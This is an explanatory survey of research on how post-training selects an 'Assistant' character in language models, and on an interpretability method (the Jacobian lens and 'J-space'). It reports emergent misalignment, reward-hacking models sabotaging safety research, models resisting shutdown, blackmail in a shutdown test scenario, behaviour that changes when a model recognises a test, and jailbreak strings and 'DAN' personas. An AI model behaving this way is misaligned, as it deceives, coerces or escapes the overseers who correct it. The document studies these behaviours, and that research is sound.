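2. Post-training updates the distribution. Each training example pairs a prompt with an answer, and characters who would give that answer become more probable.
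3. The result is still a distribution, so the prompt and chance continue to affect which version of the Assistant appears.
4. The Assistant's traits largely determine how the finished product behaves.

To predict what a training example will do, one therefore asks what sort of character would give this answer to this prompt. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character in general. Written as Bayes' rule,

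$$P(\text{character} \mid \text{examples}) \;\propto\; P(\text{character}) \prod_i P(\text{answer}_i \mid \text{prompt}_i, \text{character})$$

This is the same calculation as inferring a task from examples in a prompt, except that training stores the result in the parameters.

Suppose the Assistant is conscientious with probability 0.97, careless with probability 0.02 and malicious with probability 0.01. When asked for a program, these characters add a security hole with probability 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5 respectively. After one training example with such a hole, the probabilities of the three characters become 0.52, 0.21 and 0.27. After two, they become 0.03, 0.24 and 0.74. A malicious character also does harm outside code, so the training should affect the Assistant's behavior there too. But if the user had asked for the security hole, all three characters would have supplied it about equally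 often, and their probabilities would hardly change.

The rule can also distinguish between two answers that serve a developer equally well. An assistant can keep its hidden instructions confidential by denying that it has any or by declining to reveal them. A character who denies having them is lying, so Marks and colleagues expect that training the Assistant to give the denial would make it more willing to lie elsewhere.

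Under this theory, post-training can teach new skills, such as a format for requesting tools that no character in the pretraining text knew. The theory is also consistent with a network sometimes not playing the assistant. When a user sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the text "{prompt}", it continued with lines of Python, apparently because the text looked like part of a program.

### Emergent misalignment

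The best-known evidence comes from Betley and colleagues, who in 2025 trained models to write insecure code. In a typical training example, a user supplies an unfinished program, such as a health app that accepts insurance details, and the assistant adds a few lines that contain a vulnerability. In conversations unrelated to programming, the trained models sometimes said they wanted to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

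Training data doesn't have to be harmful to cause such a broad change. A model trained to use archaic bird names sometimes answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, for example by saying that the United States has 38 states. Another model learned to respond like the good Terminator from the second film. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it behaved like the evil Terminator from that film. The rule about characters explains these results, but general damage to the network would not.

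Anthropic found a similar effect when it trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks. According to Marks and colleagues, the model also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. These behaviors disappeared when Anthropic explicitly asked for the cheating in the training prompts. This method, called inoculation prompting, also worked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare training without and with such prompts to a child learning to bully and a child learning to play a bully in a school play.

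Inoculation prompting is good evidence that the bad answers alone don't cause the damage, because the answers stay essentially the same and only the prompt changes. But this result can also be explained without characters. A network trained on prompts that request cheating may learn to cheat on request, and most later prompts contain no such request.

The effect also works in the other direction. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) took a model trained to be helpful but not safe, and trained it further on two narrow subjects, harassment and illegal activity. The model then did significantly better on a general safety test, including on categories of harm excluded from the training data.

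### Traits inside the network

If training selects among characters the network has already learned, researchers should be able to find representations of those characters in its activity. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues broke GPT-4o's activity into learned features and looked for those that became more active after harmful training. They named the most influential one the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made misaligned answers more common, and weakening it made them less common. The feature also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.

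In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of work on four open models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in previously aligned models and returned misaligned models almost to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. But they conclude that subject matter alone does not cause the effect, and that the structure of the answers or phrasing typical of language models also plays an important part.

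In 2025 Chen and colleagues found directions in a model's activity for personality traits, including evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. They called these directions persona vectors. Adding one to the model's activity produces the trait. The same directions are involved whether a prompt or further training brings out the trait, as expected if both change which character the model writes. The direction for evil breaks down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which also respond to pretraining text.

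Some work with these directions does not establish causation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) criticizes a study for measuring how far misaligned models had moved along persona vectors without intervening on those vectors. It also points to two explanations of emergent misalignment that do not involve a persona.

The evidence for reuse goes beyond harmful traits. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that a probe for emotion works as well on base models as on post-trained ones. Some features appear only after post-training, though in one comparison they made up less than 1% of the total. Marks and colleagues add that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make researchers more likely to overlook evidence against the theory.

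### The Assistant axis

In work described by Anthropic, Lu and colleagues mapped where the Assistant sits among other characters. They prompted three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, to play 275 roles such as editor, jester, oracle and ghost, and recorded the models' activity for each role. The roles differed most along a direction with evaluators, consultants and analysts at one end and ghosts, hermits and leviathans at the other. This direction closely matched what they call the Assistant axis, the difference between the average activity for the Assistant and for the other roles.

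Lu and colleagues found a very similar axis in base versions of some of these models, where it was already associated with therapists, consultants and coaches, so post-training did not have to create the distinction. This fits the idea that post-training selects a character, but it could also add something new to a character that began as a consultant.

Steering a model away from the Assistant made it more willing to take on other identities, and some models invented a human past with years of professional experience. Steering toward the Assistant made models less likely to comply with 1,100 prompts that tried to obtain harmful answers, mostly by assigning the model a role. Constant steering can harm a model's abilities, however, so the researchers also tried a method that acts only when activity leaves its normal range. If $a$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, and $m$ is the lower end of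 the normal range, one can write the change to the residual stream $h$ as

$$h' = h + \max(0,\; m - h \cdot a)\, a$$

If the normal range starts at 3, the method adds 2 along the axis when the model has drifted to 1 and changes nothing when the model is at 4. The method roughly halved the rate of harmful answers without lowering scores on tests of ability.

Models also drifted away from the Assistant when no one was trying to make them. In simulated conversations, they stayed close to it during coding but drifted when users described emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation with a distressed user, Llama drifted into presenting itself as the user's romantic companion and later encouraged talk of self-harm. Keeping Llama's activity within its normal range prevented this.

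The Assistant is not special by every measure. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict which tasks a persona would prefer, then applied them to other personas. The errors leaned toward the preferences of the persona used in training. If every persona were the Assistant in a thin disguise, one would expect them to lean toward the Assistant's preferences instead.

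### Mistakes that fit no character

Some errors look unlike anything a human character would do. For example, language models have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 while solving much harder mathematics. Marks and colleagues respond by comparing such errors to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the right temperature. In both cases the author is only portraying the character. The author would have a separate aim only if the number served some other purpose, such as sending readers a coded message. Marks and colleagues think language models' errors mostly resemble an author's ignorance.

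They explain the contradictory answer about 3 + 5 = 8 in much the same way. Their best guess is that the network represents the Assistant as knowledgeable but also as someone who answers "No" to such questions, perhaps because they look like trick questions. An actor given conflicting stage directions might give a similarly confused performance.

Researchers have used automatic search to find strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. These are another difficult case, because it's hard to see why such a string would suggest a more compliant character. Marks and colleagues propose that the string interferes with the network's portrayal of the Assistant, as alcohol might interfere with an author's writing.

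### The coin-flip test

Text that the Assistant isn't supposed to write poses a harder problem. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flipped a coin to choose the assistant's task, and cut it off just before the result. Heads meant working out the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. It favored the harmless task across 50 pairs of tasks and outcomes, while the base model usually favored neither outcome by much.

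If post-training only changed the probabilities of different Assistants, the result should have stayed near 50%, because conditioning on the Assistant's past answers shouldn't affect how a user's coin lands. A tilt toward the Assistant's own preferences is easier to explain when the Assistant itself makes a supposedly random choice. *Value Leakage* (2026) found such a tilt when models picked leisure activities. The correlation between their stated preferences and their picks was 0.53 when they could use a computer's clock as a source of randomness, and 0.14 when they had a tool that flipped a fair coin.

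Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the coin-flip test on open models of up to 72 billion parameters. Nguyen paired ten harmless tasks with ten harmful ones and presented each pair four ways to cancel out any preference for the word "heads" or for the task mentioned first. Qwen 2.5 14B put 83% of the probability it assigned to "heads" and "tails" on the harmless outcome, Gemma 3 27B put 79%, and Llama 3.1 8B put only 54%. The bias usually grew with model size, and base models stayed close to 50%.

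Nguyen also asked each model directly which task it would rather do. The harmful tasks that a model disliked most tended to produce the largest bias in the coin, with a correlation of 0.62 across six models. Another test used models that other researchers had made misaligned by training them on bad advice. For Llama, training on dangerous sports advice lowered the probability of the harmless outcome from 54% to 43%, and risky financial advice lowered it to about 42%. The users in that training data made only ordinary requests, so the models hadn't learned to expect more harmful wishes from users.

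Nguyen considers two explanations for the bias. The Assistant's traits may affect how the network writes other speakers, or post-training may have given the whole predictor preferences of its own. The experiments do not distinguish between them. Nguyen proposes training models to play other characters and checking whether the bias changes with the character.

### Whether anything besides the character has goals

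Marks and colleagues use the coin-flip test to compare several views of what lies behind the Assistant. The main ones differ in how much goal-directed behavior they attribute to the network itself:

| View | Goals outside any character | What would explain the coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden agent, or "masked shoggoth" | The network has its own goals and plays the Assistant to serve them | The network has adopted preferences that mirror the Assistant's |
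| Mechanism that picks characters, or "router" | The choice of character can serve a goal | Not specified |
| Neutral simulator, or "operating system" | None | The Assistant's traits leak into other text |

A mechanism that picks characters could deceive users even if the character it picks is honest. Suppose a network can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers then train it to answer well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to write as Alice and have her lie, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial would be true, but the user would still be misled because the network could have answered as Alice.

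Other views fall in between. A second character might be playing the Assistant, as an actor plays Hamlet, and might distort the role for its own reasons. Or the network might be generating a whole story in which a helpful assistant gradually becomes corrupt, although the Assistant has no such plan. Under this last view, the network may have learned to generate stories in which events, including coin flips, generally turn out as the Assistant prefers.

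Marks and colleagues give a reason to expect most goals to belong to characters. Pretraining has already taught the network to write as people who pursue goals, and post-training consists almost entirely of dialogues that such a person could plausibly have. Reusing that ability is simpler than building a separate agent. They compare this reuse to evolution, which adapted one set of forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands.

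They also find little sign of a hidden agent in text outside chats. Given "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued it as if it were part of a programming notebook. If the network had goals of its own, one might expect them to show up in such text, though an agent with a reason to hide its goals might hide them there too. There are exceptions, including the coin flips. Another is that Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when continuing a list of instructions for making a biological weapon.

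### Is the theory too easy to defend?

In a comment on the post, one critic argued that the theory could have explained the opposite of most of its evidence. For example, if training on insecure code had not made models hostile, the theory's defenders could have said that most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so training on it should make the Assistant careless. The critic wanted predictions made before the experiments, but conceded that the result with bird names was harder to reinterpret.

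One researcher behind the theory replied that the training code did not look like ordinary carelessness, estimating that about a sixth of the examples gave everyone full access to a file for no apparent reason. The researcher also argued that the theory only needs malice to become more common than before, not to become likely. The arithmetic of this argument is correct. Suppose the Assistant starts out careless with probability 0.2 and malicious with probability 0.001, and the chances of a security hole are as in the earlier example. One training example raises the probability of malice from 0.1% to 1%, while carelessness remains a far better explanation at 82%.

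If Bayes' rule is taken literally, each further security hole in this example multiplies the odds of malice against carelessness by 2.5, so malice would be about 98% probable after ten examples. But the same author says that broadly malicious behavior is quite rare in models trained this way. Either the training examples count as far less evidence than separate observations would, or the selected character behaves well most of the time. The theory therefore predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

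In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) studied a question on which the character account makes no clear prediction. They trained copies of Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data and asked each copy whether a description of an aligned AI system or a misaligned one fitted it better. They also collected ten answers to each of 350 questions and counted how often at least one of the ten was harmful.

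| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Worst of ten answers harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical or sports advice | 96% to 100% | 87% to 93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |

When the model trained on insecure code was shown one of its harmful answers beside an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to write, it chose its own answer only 14% of the time, compared with 97% for its harmless answers. These results give little support to the theory that training selects a character, because the theory did not predict which data would produce an openly malicious character and which would produce a deceptive or self-deceived one, and it could have described either outcome. A preliminary analysis by Weckauff and colleagues suggests a simpler explanation, that the directions for harmful behavior and for self-assessment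 are almost independent and training can change one without the other.

Harmful training may also damage a network's ability to portray characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) had models answer questionnaires in various roles. After harmful training, the models chose extreme ratings more often and answered less consistently when asked the same question again in the same role. In one large model, the internal differences between roles also varied along fewer dimensions. Selecting a different character would not by itself cause these effects.

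Blaming errors on limited ability could protect the theory from almost any strange behavior, but this explanation can be tested. Errors caused by limited ability should become rarer in more capable models and should not consistently favor one outcome. The bias in the coin flips usually grows with model size and favors the tasks the Assistant prefers, so it fails both tests. This result counts against the strict view that post-training only changes the probabilities of different Assistants, but it does not refute the broader claim that the Assistant's traits largely determine behavior. That claim would be hard to refute with any single result because "largely" has no agreed measure.

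### The character nobody finished writing

Even if training selects a character, developers have to specify which one. In *the void* (2025), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that developers described the early assistant only as helpful, harmless and honest, without the history, tastes or relationships that a person in a text would have. Models had to fill in these details, partly from what people write about AI.

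Claude Opus 4 did this kind of filling in when researchers started its reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". A machine that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded this goal, so it probably came from such texts.

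In discussing the essay, nostalgebraist recommended writing a character with many traits and treating all training as part of that writing. Helpfulness would then follow from who the character is, instead of being a separate target. One reader objected that the character a model absorbs may differ from the one its developers describe. The reader pointed out that assistants say they would not resist shutdown, but some have resisted it in tests.

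The essay also suggested that public writing about misaligned AI could make later models worse. Replying to nostalgebraist, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger agreed with nearly everything else but doubted that such writing has a substantial effect. Marks and colleagues cite a later study by Tice and colleagues, who in 2026 increased the share of pretraining text that described AI systems behaving badly and found that the resulting assistant behaved worse. More text about well-behaved AI had the opposite effect. The study shows that such text affects the assistant's behavior when researchers deliberately add more of it, but not how much ordinary discussion contributes.

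### Heavier reinforcement learning

Marks and colleagues expect longer training on results to make goals that belong to no character more likely. They had not found the theory becoming less useful during 2025, when developers greatly increased such training, but they describe this as an intuitive impression. Critics think the theory is becoming less useful. One argued that the exact wording of a prompt matters much less than it used to, and that this shows models moving away from their pretraining text. A defender replied that a model can stop behaving like a base model and still write as a character, since a person would also respond sensibly to an awkwardly worded request.

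Training that rewards results can change a model's behavior by changing the character it adopts. Wang and colleagues found that the reasoning model o3-mini originally often referred to its role as ChatGPT in its chain of thought. After reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect advice, it mentioned other personas on substantially more prompts, including "AntiGPT" and "DAN", names that users had invented for versions of ChatGPT without restrictions. The model had begun to write as a persona that fitted the rewarded behavior, although the reward did not specify one.

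There is also evidence that post-training changes the predictor itself. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain models were about the next token using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

The entropy of a model's next-token prediction is zero if one token is certain and 0.69 if two are equally likely. For Llama-3.1-70B, the median was 0.02 on its own chat answers and 1.74 on ordinary web text. Familiar style explains only part of this gap. When five post-trained models processed their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts, each had the lowest entropy on its own answers. The base version of Llama showed no such difference.

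Given an open-ended prompt, post-trained models had also largely fixed the topic of their answer before writing the first token, unlike base models. When the researchers began the answer on another topic, uncertainty rose. Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret these results as a shift from simulating a character to "enaction", in which the network treats its outputs as its own actions.

The effect doesn't depend entirely on the Assistant. Models told to write as a pirate or a scientist also recognized their own text in this sense, although uncertainty was lowest for the default Assistant. Part of the mechanism exists before post-training, since even a base model becomes more certain after a run of unsurprising tokens. Greater certainty about a model's own text is also not a goal.

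Asvin G. and Lindsey also compared versions of OLMo 3 from different stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the model recognized its own text only in the Assistant's part of a chat. Preference tuning extended this recognition to other text, and training on results strengthened it. Nguyen's coin-flip bias appeared during preference tuning. Afterwards it barely changed in plain text but grew further with the chat layout. In a second version of OLMo, whose preference data ranked reasoning instead of chat answers, the bias never appeared, even after training on results. For this model, the bias therefore depended more on what the training rewarded than on whether reinforcement learning was used.

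OLMo's training was modest by the standards of the largest developers, so it is weak evidence about much longer runs. The growth of reward-seeking during o3's training is more relevant but ambiguous, because human writing contains many people who work out what an examiner wants, and training may have selected a character of that kind. A goal that appeared across unrelated characters and resembled nothing in the pretraining text would be much harder for the theory to explain.

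## July 2026: concepts a model uses without writing them down

Post-trained models have often settled on the topic of an answer before they write its first token, so their activity must already contain information that the text does not. Attribution graphs can reveal some of it, but they take a lot of work to make. In July 2026 Anthropic published a method that takes less work and turns the activity at any layer into a list of words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and found that Claude models depend on a small set of representations for much of the reasoning they don't write down.

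### The Jacobian lens

An older method, the logit lens, takes the residual stream at a middle layer and applies the matrix that the model normally uses after its last layer to score tokens. This works fairly well in late layers. Earlier layers represent the same concepts along different directions, so the result there is often gibberish. The Jacobian lens adds a translation step:

1. At one layer and position in a text, Gurnee and colleagues calculate how a tiny change in each number of the residual stream would change the final layer's numbers, at that position and at every later one. Mathematicians call a table of such effects a Jacobian.
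2. They average these tables over many positions in 1,000 passages of text, which gives one matrix per layer.
3. To read the activity on a new prompt, they multiply it by this matrix and then score every token in the usual way. The tokens with the highest scores are the readout.

In symbols,

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

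where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average, $W_U$ is the model's own scoring matrix and "norm" is a rescaling step. Without $J_\ell$, the second formula is the logit lens.

The averaging separates what a representation stands for from how the model uses it in one prompt. Suppose a direction stands for "spider". In a prompt that asks about legs, a small push along this direction raises the score of "eight" by 3 and leaves "spider" unchanged. In nine other prompts, the same push leaves "eight" unchanged, and in six of those it raises "spider" by 1. From the first prompt alone, we would conclude that the direction means "eight". Averaged over all ten, the push raises "eight" by 0.3 and "spider" by 0.6.

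Including later positions also matters, because a method that considers only the next token can easily miss concepts the model has already retrieved. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains this with an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" at once, although that is unlikely to be the next word.

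### The J-space

The lens assigns every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. The vocabulary has far more tokens than the residual stream has entries, so combining enough of these directions could reconstruct almost any activity. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the patterns built from only a few directions, typically at most 25, without negative weights. The activity at any position then splits into a J-space part, which is the closest such pattern, and a remainder.

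In the middle layers, about 25 directions were typically active at once, and they never explained more than 10% of the variation in activity. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) therefore describes the J-space as holding a few dozen concepts and accounting for less than a tenth of the activity.

But 25 directions do not amount to 25 separate ideas. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far appeared in the readouts at any one point, and only one or two in any single layer. When the list came from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 words appeared after the model had read only the first few. Many directions together probably represented the category.

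Readouts from the first third of the layers were mostly noise, and those from the last few layers just gave the next token. The layers in between contained intermediate results. On "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", 21, then 42, then 49 reached the top of Claude Opus 4.5's readout, each in a later layer. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. It wrote only the sentence, but the readout contained "nine" and, in later layers, "seven".

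### Swapping one concept for another

A lens, like a probe, can detect information that the model doesn't use, so Gurnee and colleagues also intervened. To swap two concepts, they measured how much of each direction the residual stream contained and exchanged the amounts. If $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the directions for "spider" and "ant", and $c_s$ and $c_t$ are the amounts, the new residual stream is

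$$h' = h + (c_t - c_s)\,v_s + (c_s - c_t)\,v_t$$

If the stream contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap removes 4 units of "spider", adds 4 of "ant", and leaves the rest of the stream unchanged.

Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. After the swap it answered 6, although neither animal's name appeared in the prompt or the answer. In 50 similar prompts, swapping the unstated concept for a random one from the same category produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. A swap from "fight" to "light" also changed a planned rhyme and the word before it, from "coming fight" to "morning light".

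Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the animal swap didn't change the answer directly. If it had done so because the "spider" direction contains some of the direction for "8", both swaps should have taken effect in the same layers.

Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether the J-space part of a concept matters more than the rest. For 90 prompts, they estimated the representation of each unstated concept without the lens, by averaging the model's activity over other prompts that implied the concept. The J-space part explained 10% to 15% of the variance in these representations, but swapping that part alone changed the answer 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder changed the answer 28% of the time, but only 6% of the time when they held the concept's J-space activity at its original level, so most of the remainder's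 effect had also passed through the J-space.

A model can use the same representation to answer several kinds of question. After its representation of "France" was replaced with that of "China", the model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. Anthropic adds that it gave the yuan as the currency. If the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, this single change should not have altered all four answers.

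This example worked better than most. In a wider test with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space, especially with numbers. Either the model handles small numbers elsewhere, or it represents them in directions that don't match the number words.

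### Automatic and flexible processing

Some tasks don't depend on the J-space even when the relevant concept is in it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage that never named the language, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model read the question that followed.

| Task | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
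| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence in the passage | Yes | Yes |

The pattern held across eight passages. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in all the tasks, so its presence there did not show whether the model was using it.

In other tasks, the information enters the J-space only when a question requires it. Claude tracks the length of a line to decide where to break it, as described earlier. While Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with line breaks, no numbers appeared in the readout, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the breaks. When someone asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The swap also changed the answer from F to S when someone asked which letter the number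 starts with.

Gurnee and colleagues call processing that bypasses the J-space "automatic", by analogy with things people do without deliberate attention. They also suggest defining the word as independence from the J-space. That definition cannot be used to predict which tasks will need the J-space, and they say they have no general way to predict this.

### Removing the J-space

Swaps test one concept at a time, so Gurnee and colleagues tested the J-space as a whole by removing the ten most active directions at every position across a range of layers. They kept directions for words the model was already likely to output next, because removing those would have impaired its ability to produce text rather than its reasoning.

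Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently and mostly predicted the same next words in ordinary text. It could classify sentiment, judge whether a sentence was grammatical, find answers in a passage and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. With the widest range of layers removed, its accuracy on questions that need an unstated intermediate step fell from nearly perfect to almost zero. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became much worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5.

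Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space. That fits the multiple-choice results, but scores on open trivia questions also fell well below Haiku's. Picking the right answer from several options seems to depend less on the J-space than producing it does.

Math problems were much less affected when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. This supports the earlier explanation of why a chain of thought helps.

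### What a model can report about itself

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the readout just before the model gave that answer. When they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby", the model said it had thought of rugby.

In another test, the researchers told the model that they might inject a "thought" into its activity and asked what it noticed. They added the direction for "lightning" at every token of the user's message. The model named lightning when it described the thought but did not use the word elsewhere in its reply. Across 100 concepts, it named the injected one in more than half of the trials.

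The J-space is connected to such reports partly by construction, because the lens is designed to find directions that make the model more likely to output a word. A more informative test is to inject the rest of a concept's representation, which accounts for about 93% of its variance. This produced few correct reports, even at several times the strength. Gurnee and colleagues also switched off the 1% of attention heads that best copy J-space content between positions. The rate of correct reports fell from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads did not lower it.

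A model's statements about itself can therefore depend on its internal state rather than only imitating how people describe their thoughts. But a statement can name the right concept and still be wrong about where it came from. When the researchers injected nothing and began the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought, the most likely next word was "elephant". That word had also appeared in the readout while the model was reading the question, so the prompt was probably its source. A model's reports about its methods are even less reliable, as Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 showed.

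Claude's descriptions of experience also depend on the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues removed part of it, Claude described its own "stream of consciousness" more flatly and mechanically. The same happened when it described a person waiting by the phone for bad news, so the effect is not limited to self-description.

### Reactions to a message the model is still reading

The J-space already exists in the base model, but post-training changes what it contains while the model reads a user's message. In one test, a user mentioned taking Tylenol and said "all my pain is gone" before asking for anything. At the word "is", the post-trained model's readout contained "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" when the dose was 8,000 mg, and "safe" and "safely" when it was 1,000 mg. The base model's readout contained "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. The two models gave similar replies, but the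 base model tended to represent the danger only once the reply began.

Messages that mentioned a death in passing gave a similar result. Words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked higher in the post-trained model's readout than in the base model's as it read the message. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the post-trained model can use its activity at these positions to prepare the Assistant's reply because, unlike a base model, it doesn't have to predict the user's next word.

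Post-training also seems to add signs of self-monitoring. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no obviously correct answer, then made it begin a reply by choosing the option it had rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout, but the model still argued for the rejected option in 88% of cases. In another test, they told it not to think about a concept while copying a sentence. The concept usually appeared in the readout anyway. "Damn" also appeared in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the base model. The researchers are more cautious about this result, because the instruction might bring up such words even if the model followed it.

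### Unwritten judgments and behavior

One of these unwritten judgments is that a situation is a test. In a known test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout before the model had written anything, and the model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for such words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, and the share of runs in which it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%.

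Nanda points out that this drop complicates the result. The removal may just have stopped the model from writing words like "fake", and what a model writes in its reasoning affects what it does next. The experiment therefore supports the claim that recognizing a test made blackmail less likely, but it gives weaker support to the claim that unwritten recognition did so by itself.

Gurnee and colleagues also tried to change behavior through the J-space. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, training it to say something different when asked should also change how it acts when nobody asks. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of thousands of tasks with questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?", and trained it only on answers based on ethical principles. In one later test without such questions, the model had to report on work in which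 an AI agent had invented a software bug. Its average dishonesty score, from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22 but had no effect on the original model.

On a second test, with hidden instructions to deceive users, removing such directions reversed only part of the improvement. Nanda thinks several theories of how language models work could have predicted the training result. For example, the theory that training selects a character also implies that a model trained to write honest reflections would behave more honestly. The removal experiment is more specific evidence because it shows that much of the change depended on identifiable directions.

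### The comparison with the brain

Gurnee and colleagues designed many of their experiments around global workspace theory, which the cognitive scientist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. In this theory, many specialized processes in the brain work in parallel and largely in isolation. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where all of these processes can use it. A person can then report it, reason with it and use it in new tasks.

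In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, see close parallels between the J-space and the brain's workspace in limited capacity, role in reports and use across many tasks. They also list differences. Activity in the brain's workspace can sustain itself by circulating through loops, but information passes through a transformer's layers only once for each token. The network's depth, and the tokens it writes and then reads back, may partly make up for this. Claude also has no body, and conversations do not change its parameters.

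Gurnee and colleagues at first found no clear evidence of "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. They then blended the embeddings of two country names and put the blend into sentences about, for instance, a place someone wanted to visit. In early layers, the model's activity changed gradually with the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, where the readable layers begin, the activity stayed close to the pattern for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them as the proportions changed.

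Dehaene and Naccache also suggested a test of deliberate avoidance. Claude read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and had to name a different country. Removing the "France" direction from the earlier readable layers made Claude name France by mistake about five times as often, although it could still name France when asked to. This resembles how the front of the brain helps people hold back a habitual response.

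Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, argue in the invited commentary that there is strong evidence for a set of specially accessible representations. They are less sure that these representations form a single workspace, because those used for arithmetic and those used for creative writing, for example, might become accessible through separate mechanisms. The lens selects directions with broad effects on later output, so finding that they have broad effects inside the model does not by itself show that they belong to one system.

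None of these groups claims to have shown that Claude has subjective experiences. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on the question. Dehaene and Naccache believe that consciousness consists of making information widely available and monitoring oneself. They think Claude has many of the ingredients of consciousness, but they urge caution in comparing it with a human mind. Butlin and colleagues remain highly uncertain.

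### Limits and replications

The lens can name only concepts that have a token of their own. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as two separate words that a reader has to connect. The readout doesn't show how concepts are related, so a reader who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" can't tell from the list alone that the spider has eight legs. Some readouts make no sense. Researchers can't tell whether the model has no such concepts yet in its early layers or the lens fails to read them there. They also don't know what determines which information enters the J-space.

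Averaging over all later positions may also add noise. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that the measured effects are concentrated in a small share of position pairs, including each position's effect on itself. It proposes building the lens only from the strongest pairs.

Most of the published tests used Anthropic's own models, but others can try the method with modest resources. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia built a lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 passages. Their tests with several languages and with misspelled words worked, and swaps had a weak effect on the model's reports. Their tests with poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because the researchers made errors or because the model is weaker.

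Their results on multi-step questions were ambiguous because swapping the final answer directly worked better than swapping the intermediate step. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. If a model represents Paris roughly as "France" plus "capital city", changing "France" also changes the answer, without a separate second step.

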